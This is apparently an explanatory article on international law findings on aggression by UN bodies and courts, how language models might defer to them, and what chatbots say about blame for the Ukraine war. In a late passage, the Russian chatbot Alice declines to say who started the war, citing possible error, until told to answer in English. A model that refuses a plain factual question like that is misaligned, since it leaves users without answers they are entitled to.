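# Should language models defer to formal international legal findings on aggression?

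## What is aggression in international law, and who can declare it?

In international law, aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the UN and set the modern rules on going to war. Four bodies can make formal findings on aggression: the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court. A formal finding is a statement about the legality of a use of force that a body adopts under its own procedure. Whether language models should defer to these findings when people ask about wars depends partly on what the findings are. They range from binding judgments reached after years of argument to non-binding texts adopted by a vote of governments.

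A person who asks "who is to blame for this war?" may want to know which state used force first, which state broke the law, or who is morally at fault. The last is probably what "blame" means in most conversations. Suppose a state called Tormark supplies weapons to rebels in neighbouring Veldia for three years, and then the Veldian army crosses the border and occupies two of Tormark's provinces. Veldia sent its army in first, but both states may well have broken the law. Someone who thinks Tormark's government wanted a war, and did what it could to get one, might put most of the moral blame there even after a court had ruled against Veldia. Formal findings are about the law. They can contain good evidence on who attacked first, but no UN body has the job of deciding moral blame, or culpability, which is the subject of just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when fighting a war is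 right.

Real wars produce the same mixture of claims within days. When the United States and Israel bombed Iran in early 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the strikes violated international law, and he also condemned Iran's retaliation. The US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, called his country's actions lawful. Marieke de Hoon, who teaches international criminal law at the University of Amsterdam, called the attacks a crime of aggression. Newsday (2026) reported all three views, none of which is a formal finding. Guterres spoke as head of the UN's staff, and no UN body had voted on his statement.

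### The Charter's rules on force

Under Article 2(4) of the Charter, every member must not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council immediately.

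These rules make up the law on when states may use force, which lawyers treat separately from the rules on how armies may fight. A state can have a right to fight and still commit war crimes. De Hoon applied this distinction to Iran in the Newsday report, saying that Iran had a right of self-defence but that this did not permit it to attack civilian infrastructure in other countries.

Veldia would claim self-defence, so its case depends on whether Tormark's help for the rebels was an armed attack. It probably was not, because the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that arming rebels can breach the ban on force without amounting to an armed attack. On that view, Tormark broke the law by arming the rebels, and Veldia broke it more seriously by invading. The case would be harder to judge if Tormark had been massing troops on the border and Veldia had struck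 first. Lawyers disagree about how close an attack must be before a state may act against it, and Article 51 does not settle the question.

Article 39 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to determine whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms. Delegates at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the text, rejected proposals to define aggression.

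### The 1974 definition

A year later the judges at Nuremberg convicted German leaders of crimes against peace, the older name for the crime of aggression, and called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime". The Cologne law professor Claus Kreß calls this an imperfect breakthrough in *80 Years After Nuremberg’s Foundational Moment* (2026). The Soviet Union was one of the powers judging the case, and although there were ample reasons to charge Stalin too, for wars against Poland, the Baltic States and Finland, doing so was politically impossible.

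Governments took nearly three more decades to agree on what aggression meant. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 introduction for the UN's legal library, recounts how an expert of the International Law Commission, the UN's panel of lawyers, concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Three special committees of governments then failed to produce a definition. Cold War tensions explain part of the delay. There was also a reasonable worry that any list of aggressive acts would have gaps and so mislead people, and some governments feared that a definition would limit the UN's options when it was trying to make peace. A fourth committee reached a compromise, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 14 December 1974 as Resolution 3314.

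Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) defines aggression in general terms as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. Most of this wording comes from the Charter's Article 2(4), but the definition leaves out threats, so a state that only threatens to invade breaches the Charter but does not commit aggression.

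Article 2 is the only part of the definition in which it matters who used force first. It treats a state's first use of armed force "in contravention of the Charter" as prima facie evidence of aggression, which means it establishes aggression unless something outweighs it. Using force first is not enough by itself, since a state that does so with the Security Council's authorisation has not contravened the Charter. The Council may also decide that a finding of aggression would not be justified in light of other circumstances, for instance because the acts or their consequences were not grave enough.

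Article 3 is a list of acts that qualify, subject to Article 2, whether or not anyone has declared war:

- invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it (however briefly) as a result, or annexing it by force;
- bombarding it;
- blockading its ports or coasts;
- attacking its armed forces or its sea and air fleets;
- keeping troops in a host country beyond the terms on which it let them in;
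- letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries whose attacks are as grave as the other acts on the list, or being substantially involved in sending them.

Veldia's invasion clearly falls under the first entry. Tormark supplied weapons but sent nobody. Its conduct comes closest to the entry on armed bands, but the drafting history counts in its favour. According to Wilmshurst, this provision was one of the hardest to agree on, and negotiators succeeded only by narrowing earlier wording about organising and supporting such groups to "sending" them.

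The remaining articles mostly set limits. The list is not exhaustive, and under Article 4 the Council may decide that other acts are also aggression. No political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression (Article 5), so Veldia could not justify it by arguing that Tormark had a dreadful government. Uses of force that were lawful under the Charter stay lawful (Article 6). Article 7 protects the right of peoples under colonial and racist regimes, or other alien domination, to struggle for self-determination and to seek support. Tormark's lawyers would cite it if the Veldian rebels were fighting colonial rule.

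The Assembly intended the resolution as guidance for the Security Council, but according to Wilmshurst, the Council has rarely if ever used it that way. The International Court of Justice has treated the provision on armed bands as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether the rest of the resolution has that status. A model that matches the invasion of Tormark to the first entry on the resolution's list and announces that Veldia committed aggression has done its own legal analysis. The analysis may be sound, but nobody has made a finding for the model to defer to.

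### From the act to the crime

Resolution 3314 (1974) mainly concerns the conduct of states. The current definition for prosecuting individuals is Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court's member states agreed on this definition at Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. *The crime of aggression* (Review Conference of the Rome Statute, 2010) repeats the resolution's general definition and list of acts, but narrows them considerably.

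Only a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action can commit the crime. That could include Veldia's president and the head of its army, but would exclude its tank crews. The leader must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act of aggression, and the act must be, by its "character, gravity and scale", a manifest violation of the Charter. The conference adopted an understanding that none of those three components can meet the standard by itself. Sincerely believing that the war was legal is no defence, because the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant knew the facts that made it a manifest violation.

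No court has interpreted "manifest", so its meaning in practice is still somewhat open. crimeofaggression.info's *Why ICC States Parties Should Ratify the Crime of Aggression Amendments* (2026), a paper by the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression, reports wide agreement that it means force that is both unambiguously unlawful and serious in its consequences. An hour-long Veldian raid that blew up one border post might be unlawful without anyone having committed the crime of aggression. The same could be true of a large intervention whose legality competent lawyers genuinely dispute. The claim that Veldia's president committed the crime of aggression therefore needs more proof than the claim that Veldia committed aggression. De Hoon's statement about Iran was the kind that needs more proof.

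### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others, which the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain from some decisions on settling it peacefully. That duty does not apply under Chapter VII of the Charter, which gives the Council the power to determine aggression, so a permanent member can veto a finding against itself.

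The Security Council is the most powerful of the four bodies because UN members have agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out its decisions. But it is not a court, and it has no duty to hear witnesses, consider both sides' legal arguments or give reasons. A Council resolution that calls an invasion aggression shows that at least nine governments supported that description and that no permanent member vetoed it. Such agreement is good evidence of a kind, since rival powers seldom share an interest in condemning the same state. The exact wording also matters, because the Council can respond to an invasion by declaring a breach of the peace, and a model that reports this as a finding of aggression overstates it.

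Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes. If ten states are absent and sixty abstain, 123 votes are cast and 82 are enough to pass the recommendation, about 42 percent of the membership. The Charter also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. The Assembly has come to read this limit narrowly, and since its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950 it has taken up wars on which a veto kept the Council from acting.

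A UN General Assembly resolution about a war is a recommendation that member states have no legal duty to follow, and diplomats negotiate its text. It shows what many governments were willing to endorse, and over time such votes can be evidence of what states take the law to be. Not every resolution contains a finding, since one may call for a ceasefire and a withdrawal without describing anyone's conduct as unlawful.

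### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the UN's main court and has fifteen judges. According to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance*, the court has two roles, which are settling legal disputes that states submit to it and advising UN bodies on legal questions.

Only states can be parties to a dispute before the Court, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. *How the Court Works* (Federal Bar Association, 2023) lists ways to do this, including a special agreement to bring one dispute and a treaty clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. A state can also make a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in general. This need for consent largely determines what the judges can rule on in a war. Suppose Veldia has made no such declaration, and the only relevant treaty that both states have signed is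 the convention against genocide. Tormark can sue under it. The judges can then decide whether Veldia breached that convention, but not whether the invasion was aggression, even if the answer seems obvious to them.

A judgment is the Court's final decision on the claims before it. It binds only the parties to that case, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council. A judgment on the merits is among the strongest evidence available because both sides have normally had the chance to argue and to challenge each other's evidence, and the judges give written reasons that anyone can check. However, judgments usually take years, and most people have stopped asking language models about the conflict by the time one is issued.

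The Court can quickly order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. The judges need only find that they appear to have jurisdiction, that the rights in question are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. These orders are binding, as the Court held in 2001 in a case between Germany and the United States, but they don't decide the merits. An order that Veldia halt its operations would legally oblige Veldia to stop, but it would not establish that the invasion was unlawful. News reports often blur this distinction, and a model trained on them may well do the same.

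An advisory opinion answers a legal question from one of five UN organs or sixteen specialised agencies. States cannot ask for one themselves. The same judges apply the same law as in a judgment and give reasons at similar length, but the opinion is not binding. It deserves about as much weight as a judgment on what the law is, but rather less on contested facts, because no opposing parties present evidence for the judges to test, and the judges often work from material that the UN supplies.

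### The International Criminal Court

The ICC, also in The Hague, is independent of the UN and tries individuals. Its jurisdiction over aggression began on 17 July 2018. The Coalition for the ICC's *What is the crime of aggression?* lists three ways a case can start: a member state refers a situation, the Security Council refers one, or the prosecutor opens an investigation on their own initiative.

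Unless the Council makes the referral, the ICC has no jurisdiction over aggression committed by a non-member state's nationals or on its territory. This excludes many wars. The United States, Israel and Iran are all non-members, so the ICC could not take up the 2026 strikes as aggression without a Council referral. Russia is also a non-member, so supporters of Ukraine set up a separate Special Tribunal. Its purpose is to apply the crime internationally "for the first time since the Second World War" (Schophaus, 2026, *A Significant Precedent*).

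ICC member states can opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression by declaration. Lawyers dispute whether the court has jurisdiction when only one of the two states has ratified the Kampala amendments. Most governments and experts who have taken a position think ratification by either the victim or the aggressor is enough, provided the aggressor has not opted out, according to crimeofaggression.info. Others think both must have ratified. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) counts 49 ratifications among 125 members and notes that there had been no investigation of the crime. The 49 states listed in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Amendments on the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute*, include no permanent member of the Security Council. In 2029 the members will consider a proposal to bring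 the rules on aggression into line with those on genocide and war crimes.

Where the court has jurisdiction, a prosecutor acting without a Council referral must first check whether the Council has found an act of aggression. If it has, the investigation can go ahead. If six months pass without such a finding, the prosecutor needs permission from the judges of the Pre-Trial Division, and the Council can still suspend the case. Under the rules governments agreed on, a finding of aggression by the Council or any other outside body does not bind the ICC's judges. crimeofaggression.info's *Frequently asked questions* explains this as a matter of due process, since a defendant is entitled to have the court decide whether the aggression took place.

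A conviction would be strong proof that the state had committed aggression, since it would require that finding and the judges must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal would be much weaker evidence that the state had not, because the war may have been illegal but not manifestly so, or the defendant may not have been in control. An arrest warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, and a warrant for war crimes has no bearing on whether the war itself was lawful.

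### Three degrees of deference

A language model can defer to findings like these to different degrees. Suppose the General Assembly has voted 118 to 7, with 41 abstentions, for a resolution calling Veldia's invasion aggression, and no court has ruled.

In the weakest form of deference, the model reports a body's finding without adopting it. Its answer might be, "The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 7 to call Veldia's invasion of Tormark aggression, while Veldia says it acted in self-defence."

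A model that treats findings as a presumption goes further and adopts them unless there are strong reasons not to. It might answer, "Veldia's invasion was an act of aggression, as the General Assembly found, and Tormark's arming of the rebels does not give Veldia a good claim of self-defence." Article 2 of the 1974 definition works the same way, treating a first use of force as aggression until something outweighs it.

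Under binding deference, the model states the formal finding as its answer and gives no verdict where no finding exists. For example, it would say, "Veldia committed aggression against Tormark, but I can't say whether Tormark committed aggression by arming the rebels, because no UN body or court has ruled on it."

The presumption and binding deference produce the same verdict on the invasion, but the presumption lets the model add that Tormark probably broke the law as well, and cite the 1986 judgment for it. The model could also change its verdict if, for example, documents showed that Tormark's own soldiers had attacked Veldian towns the night before the invasion, which would make the case for self-defence much stronger. Under binding deference, it would have to repeat the Assembly's finding until the Assembly or a court revised it.

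None of the three can draw more from a finding than the body decided. If the only ruling were an ICJ order for Veldia to halt its operations during the case, even a model under binding deference could report only that the Court had ordered the halt and had not yet decided who was in the right.

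## What have UN bodies and courts found about actual wars?

UN bodies have only occasionally called a war or an attack aggression, and the International Court of Justice has never ruled that a state committed it. UN bodies have more often condemned an attack in other words, such as "breach of the peace" or "armed intervention", or called for a ceasefire without assigning blame. Their choice of words is a poor guide to how serious the attack was. A model that relied on searching UN documents for "aggression" would therefore give some misleading answers about the wars of the last eighty years.

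In 1967 the British MP Emanuel Shinwell asked the government to publish a list of the acts of aggression that the UN had found since 1945. George Thomson, the minister who replied, saw no need for one, saying that the General Assembly had made a single finding, against China in Korea, and the Security Council had made none. His answer in the parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 June 1967 vol 749 cc15-6W*, 1967) also mentions four Assembly resolutions that have "aggression" in their titles but make no finding of it. They dealt with accusations by Burma against China and by Cuba against the United States. A language model could easily mistake such a title for a finding of aggression.

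### The General Assembly, from Korea onwards

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Security Council called the invasion a breach of the peace and recommended that members help South Korea, which it could do because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. By the time Chinese troops were fighting for the North, the Soviet delegate had returned, and a Soviet veto stopped the Council from acting against China. The UN General Assembly then took up the matter and found, in *Resolution 498 (V)* (1951), that the Chinese government had "itself engaged in aggression in Korea" by helping those who were already committing aggression and by fighting UN forces.

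The finding passed by 44 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions. About 73 percent of the sixty members supported it, almost exactly the share that condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The People's Republic of China had no vote. The Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat and voted in favour. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1951, India voted against, partly because it thought that condemning China and offering talks in the same text would spoil the talks. Egypt and Syria abstained because they believed that peaceful means had not been exhausted. The Syrian delegate added that his abstention did not mean he approved of China's behaviour, so a model that counted Syria on China's side would misrepresent his position.

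The General Assembly used the word "aggression" more freely in the 1970s and 1980s, often about southern Africa and Israel. Assembly for Peace's *Responses to Use of Force* (2024), part of a handbook by the United Nations University, lists the main cases. The Assembly found that South Africa had committed aggression by occupying Namibia and attacking other countries in the region. It also found that Israel had committed aggression by annexing the Golan Heights and by bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, an act it called "premeditated and unprecedented".

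The General Assembly used milder terms for some operations much larger than the raid on the Iraqi reactor, which was over in minutes. It condemned the Soviet Union's use of force in Hungary in 1956 as contrary to the Charter and to peace treaties, and called the US-led invasion of Grenada in 1983 a "flagrant violation of international law". After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, where its troops stayed for nine years, the Assembly deplored an "armed intervention" without naming the Soviet Union.

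In many wars the Assembly's main concern has been to stop the fighting. Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse (2026), in *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations*, examined 46 conflicts on which the Assembly has passed resolutions since 1950, 25 of them between states. Its most common response was to call for a halt to hostilities or attacks. In 34 of the 46 cases it acted after a permanent member had vetoed a Council resolution, or after what the researchers count as an implied veto. They chose the cases partly to fill gaps in the earlier handbook, so these proportions may not hold for every war. According to the handbook, findings of aggression have become less common since 2000, with Ukraine as the exception.

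### The Security Council

On 31 March 1976 the UN Security Council condemned South Africa's "aggression" against Angola, where South African troops had intervened in the civil war. The official record of *Resolution 387 (1976)* gives the vote as 9 to 0, with 5 abstentions. Nine votes is the minimum, so the resolution would have failed if one supporter had abstained. The Council later confirmed how it understood the text in *Resolution 447 (1979)*, which recalled that it had "condemned South Africa's aggression" three years earlier.

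Two weeks before the Angola vote, in *Security Council resolution 386 (1976)*, the UN Security Council condemned "provocative and aggressive acts, including military incursions", against Mozambique by Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. It is hard to say whether this amounts to a finding of aggression. The word "aggressive" suggests that it does, but "provocative" suggests something less than a considered legal judgment. A careful model would quote the phrase instead of reporting that the Council found "aggression".

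The UN Security Council was blunter about Israel's air raid on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis on 1 October 1985. Israel said it was defending itself against terrorism. Three days after the raid, *Resolution 573 (1985)* condemned "the act of armed aggression perpetrated by Israel against Tunisian territory". Fourteen members voted in favour and the United States abstained.

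Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 was a far bigger attack, and within a week Iraq had declared that Kuwait was no longer a separate state. The UN Security Council met on the day of the invasion. In *Security Council resolution 660 (1990)*, it determined that there was "a breach of international peace and security", condemned the invasion and demanded an immediate and unconditional withdrawal, but it did not call the invasion aggression. No member voted against the resolution. The UN Security Council voting record shows 14 votes in favour, with Yemen not taking part. The following month the Council condemned "aggressive acts" by Iraq, but it was referring to Iraqi raids on embassies in Kuwait.

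Calling Iraq's invasion a breach of the peace rather than an act of aggression made no practical difference to Kuwait. Under the Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force in either case, and by November it had done both. But a model that deferred strictly to formal findings could say that Israel committed aggression against Tunisia, and would have to avoid saying that Iraq committed aggression against Kuwait. A model that treated findings as a presumption could report the breach of the peace and add that invading and annexing a country plainly meets the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, as long as it presented that judgment as its own.

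The Security Council and the General Assembly have sometimes described the same attack differently. In June 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Five months later the Assembly called it an act of aggression. The claim that "the UN found that Israel committed aggression" is therefore true only of the Assembly, so a model should say which body made the finding.

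### Unlawful force before the International Court of Justice

Judges have been even more reluctant to use the word "aggression" than diplomats drafting a resolution overnight, although they can take more care over legal categories. Nicaragua v. United States, the 1986 case on arming rebels, also concerned direct action by American forces and agents, who had mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. By twelve votes to three, the judges ruled that these acts broke the ban on force. They rejected the United States' argument that it was helping to defend El Salvador. They also held that arming and training the rebels involved the use of force, while merely funding them was unlawful intervention.

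The judges applied customary law because the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction on terms that excluded claims under the Charter from the case. They consulted the 1974 definition of aggression to work out what counts as an armed attack, but they did not formally conclude that the United States had committed aggression.

In Congo v. Uganda (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the Court to declare that Uganda had violated the ban on force, "including the prohibition of aggression". Ugandan troops had fought their way deep into the country, occupied the district of Ituri and supported armed groups there. By sixteen votes to one, the judges ruled that Uganda had violated the ban on force, and they called the violation grave because of the intervention's size and duration. They did not call it aggression, and they did not explain why. Two judges who agreed with the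 result, Nabil Elaraby and Bruno Simma, wrote separately that the Court should have used the word. Simma thought that if any military action to come before the Court deserved the name, Uganda's did.

These rulings come fairly close to a finding of aggression. Article 1 of the 1974 definition covers almost any armed force that one state uses against another in breach of the Charter, so anyone who accepts the 2005 judgment has most of the grounds for calling Uganda's invasion aggression. But the judges had the chance to call it that and did not. "The Court found that Uganda's invasion gravely violated the ban on force" is accurate and strong enough for most purposes. Saying that the Court "found Uganda guilty of aggression" would be wrong, because it made no finding of aggression and does not find states guilty of crimes.

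### The votes on Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the next day vetoed a draft Security Council resolution deploring it. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural decision that Russia could not veto.

On 2 March the Assembly voted by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore "in the strongest terms" Russia's "aggression" against Ukraine in violation of Article 2(4) of the Charter. It demanded that Russia withdraw immediately, completely and unconditionally. It also deplored the involvement of Belarus, where some of the Russian troops had launched their attack. Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against. China and India abstained, and twelve states did not vote.

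The Assembly's 2022 resolution is about as clear as its formal findings get. It uses the verb "deplores" where the 1951 resolution used "finds", but it names the aggressor, the victim and the rule that Russia broke. A model should give much the same answer about whether Russia committed aggression against Ukraine under any of the three degrees of deference.

The Assembly passed several more resolutions on the war. In October 2022, 143 states condemned Russia's attempted annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and in February 2023, 141 repeated the demand for withdrawal. Support was much lower on 24 February 2025, when the Assembly considered two rival texts. The one from Ukraine and its European allies, which referred to "the aggression against Ukraine" and again demanded withdrawal, passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. The United States voted against it alongside Russia.

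The other text was an American draft that mourned the dead in the "Russian Federation-Ukraine conflict" and called for a swift end to it, but did not mention that Russia had invaded Ukraine. European governments won amendments that added Russia's full-scale invasion, and the amended text passed by 93 to 8, with 73 abstentions. The United States abstained on its own amended proposal. Later that day the Security Council adopted the original American wording as Resolution 2774 by ten votes to none, while the five European members other than Russia abstained. That resolution contains no finding about who was responsible.

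In February 2026 the Assembly voted 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions, for a resolution supporting a lasting peace and calling for a ceasefire. Assembly for Peace includes 2026 among the years when the Assembly called for Russian forces to leave Ukraine.

The 2022 finding still stands despite the fall from 141 votes to 93, because the Assembly never withdrew it. The later vote was also on a different text, at a time when the main subject was how to end the war. A model could fairly tell a user that fewer states now vote for resolutions critical of Russia, but it would be wrong to say that the UN had reversed its finding that the invasion was aggression. It would also be wrong to quote "141 to 5" as if it described how governments vote today.

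### What the Court has decided about Ukraine

Ukraine could not ask the International Court of Justice to declare the invasion illegal, because Russia has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction over such claims. But both countries are parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention, which lets states take disputes about the convention to the Court. President Vladimir Putin had said the purpose of the invasion was to protect people in eastern Ukraine from genocide. Ukraine sued two days after the invasion, arguing that the accusation was false and that Russia could not lawfully use force on that basis.

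On 16 March 2022 the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately, by thirteen votes to two, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. The majority had seen no evidence to support the accusation of genocide, and doubted that the convention allows one state to use force on another's territory to prevent genocide. On that basis they found that Ukraine had a plausible right not to be attacked for this purpose, and that the right needed urgent protection. They did not decide whether the invasion was lawful. The order was legally binding, but Russia ignored it.

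On 2 February 2024, the Court ruled on which parts of Ukraine's case it could hear. It accepted jurisdiction over Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and it will decide that request later. By twelve votes to four, it held that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that Russia violated the convention by invading on the basis of a false accusation and by recognising the two regions as independent states.

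In reaching this conclusion, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that Ukraine was right about the facts. Even if Russia had accused Ukraine of genocide in bad faith and used the accusation as a pretext for invading, it would not have broken a duty in the convention. The convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, but it does not regulate when they may go to war. If the invasion was illegal, it was illegal under the Charter and the customary rules on force, which the judges had no power to apply in this case.

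The legality of the invasion is therefore no longer part of the case. If Ukraine wins everything that remains, the Court will have ruled that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide. That would reject Russia's stated reason for invading, but it would not be a ruling on the invasion itself. Russia has since brought counterclaims that accuse Ukraine of genocide. A model would be wrong to cite the February 2024 judgment as evidence that the International Court of Justice ruled that Russia committed aggression, or that it cleared Russia or found the invasion lawful, because the judgment did not decide whether the invasion was legal.

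Two days earlier, on 31 January 2024, the Court had decided an older case between the same countries, about racial discrimination and the financing of terrorism. In 2017 it had ordered both sides in that case not to make their dispute worse. The judges now held, by ten votes to five, that Russia had violated that order, and the actions they cited included the launch of the full-scale invasion. This final ruling was based on the Court's own order and not on the ban on force, so a model that calls the invasion aggression should cite the Assembly's vote of March 2022.

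### The Special Tribunal and Ukraine's own courts

The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine could eventually produce the missing judgment, though it would judge individual leaders. In June 2025, Ukraine agreed to set it up with the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU. Anderson (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”*, dates its creation to May 2026 and counts 36 founding states plus the EU. But the body they created that month was a management committee, an intergovernmental body that will fund and administer the tribunal, according to *Україна стане членом Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу щодо агресії* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal weekly Закон і Бізнес.

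Most of the founders have not yet ratified the agreement on the committee. Ukraine became the tenth state to ratify it when its parliament approved accession on 25 November 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Рада підтримала приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу щодо агресії Росії* (2026), but the committee needs sixteen ratifications. УНН's *До запуску Спецтрибуналу за агресію рф бракує 6 ратифікацій* (2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has urged the other governments to hurry. The tribunal has not tried anyone, so a model has no judgment to cite, and saying "Russia's leaders face a tribunal for aggression" would currently be an overstatement.

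Even when it opens, the tribunal will not be able to try Putin while he is president. Its prosecutor can investigate and seek to indict a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but the judges must then suspend the proceedings until that person leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. The tribunal can try other senior officials and generals, who lack this immunity, even in their absence. Its definition of the crime follows the Rome Statute, so to convict a general, the judges would have to find that Russia had committed an act of aggression in manifest violation of the Charter, which no international court has yet found in this war. A user could not infer from a long delay in Putin's own case whether he was responsible.

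Zubova (2026) reports in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* that Ukraine's domestic courts have convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of the crime, and have since refined its definition to comply with international law. In 2016 a court in Kyiv convicted two captured Russian servicemen, a captain and a sergeant, of waging an aggressive war. In 2019 another court convicted Ukraine's former president Viktor Yanukovych, in his absence, of treason and complicity in Russia's aggression.

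The convictions of the two servicemen are hard to reconcile with the international definition, since a sergeant does not control or direct what a state does. Ukraine's Supreme Court moved closer to the international rule in 2024, when it held that the crime requires effective control or substantial influence over a state's political or military actions. A model can report these verdicts, but they are not formal international findings because they come from national courts. They are also weaker evidence than an international judgment would be, because the judges, though they may well have been scrupulous, were sitting in the country under attack.

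### How people misread "plausible"

South Africa v. Israel is a genocide case, so it cannot settle whether a state committed aggression. It is relevant here because the Court's interim order used the same plausibility test as the Ukraine order, and a misunderstanding of that test has been widely repeated.

South Africa accused Israel of committing genocide in Gaza and asked the International Court of Justice for provisional measures. On 26 January 2024 the Court found that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. It ordered Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts and to allow in humanitarian aid, but did not order it to halt its military campaign. Many news reports and organisations then said that the Court had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide.

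Joan Donoghue, who was president of the Court when it made the order, corrected this in a BBC interview that April. She said the judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa had the right to bring the case, not that the claim of genocide was plausible. Some lawyers think the difference is smaller than it sounds. The judges did discuss the destruction in Gaza and statements by Israeli officials, and they found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights in question. That goes further than saying that Palestinians, like everyone else, have a right not to be victims of genocide, but it is much less than saying that Israel was probably committing it, or even that the evidence pointed that way.

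Within days of the order, a columnist for Fair Observer asked ChatGPT about it. His question quoted Human Rights Watch, which had said the order found a plausible risk of genocide, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which had called South Africa's claim "indeed plausible". ChatGPT answered, in the think tank's words, that the Court had found the claim "indeed plausible". When the columnist asked what "plausible" meant, ChatGPT repeated the mistake, saying the claim had a reasonable basis.

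The rest of ChatGPT's answer was right that the measures were binding, that the Court had not ordered a halt to the campaign, and that it had not yet ruled on whether Israel had violated the convention. This was a single conversation with a model that is now well out of date, and the user's question contained the error, so it tells us little about how often chatbots misread court orders unprompted. But people often paste a headline into a chatbot and ask what it means, and here the answer should have corrected the headline. The Court had found a plausible right to protection from genocide and ordered Israel to respect it, but had not decided whether genocide was taking place.

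## What do chatbots say about blame for wars, and what are they told to say?

Most chatbots will say that Russia started the war in Ukraine, and at least one supports this by citing the UN General Assembly. Researchers have paid much less attention to what chatbots say about other wars. In tests with invented conflicts between real countries, models judged the same conduct somewhat differently depending on which country was responsible. Developers publish rules on how their models should handle contested questions, and some governments add their own requirements. None of the rules described below tells a model to follow the findings of UN bodies or international courts.

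### Five chatbots on Ukraine

On 21 July 2026 the staff of Russia Matters, a Harvard website about Russia and its relations with the United States, put the same nine questions to five free chatbots: Claude (United States), Mistral (France), DeepSeek (China), Alice (Russia) and Lapathoniia (Ukraine). Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) reproduces the answers.

Four of the five chatbots named Russia or Vladimir Putin when asked to name one leader or country that started the war. Alice replied in Russian that there were topics on which it could be mistaken, so it had better stay silent. When the testers told it to respond in English, it answered "Russia". The same four blamed Russia when asked who bore responsibility for starting the war, and Alice again declined to answer. But when the testers asked whether this was a war or a "special military operation", which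 didn't require naming an aggressor, Alice called it a war and mentioned that international legal analysis treats it as an act of aggression.

Claude was the only chatbot to cite a UN body on who started the war. It said that the General Assembly, most international bodies and "the vast majority of governments worldwide" had condemned the invasion as a violation of Ukraine's sovereignty. This is true of the Assembly, but "vast majority" is generous for 141 votes out of 193 in 2022, and more so for 93 in 2025. On responsibility, Claude mentioned the argument that NATO's expansion had provoked Russia, but said that provocation does not legally justify a war of aggression.

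It is hard to tell whether Claude was deferring to the Assembly. On this war, the Assembly agrees with most governments and nearly all Western newspapers, so a model could have learned its answer from the newspapers and added the Assembly as support. A better test would use attacks where the formal findings are surprising. For example, the Security Council used "aggression" for Israel's raid near Tunis but not for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A model that took its wording from the Council would keep that difference, while one that relied on newspapers would probably call the invasion of Kuwait the clearer case of aggression. None of the studies in this section included a test like this.

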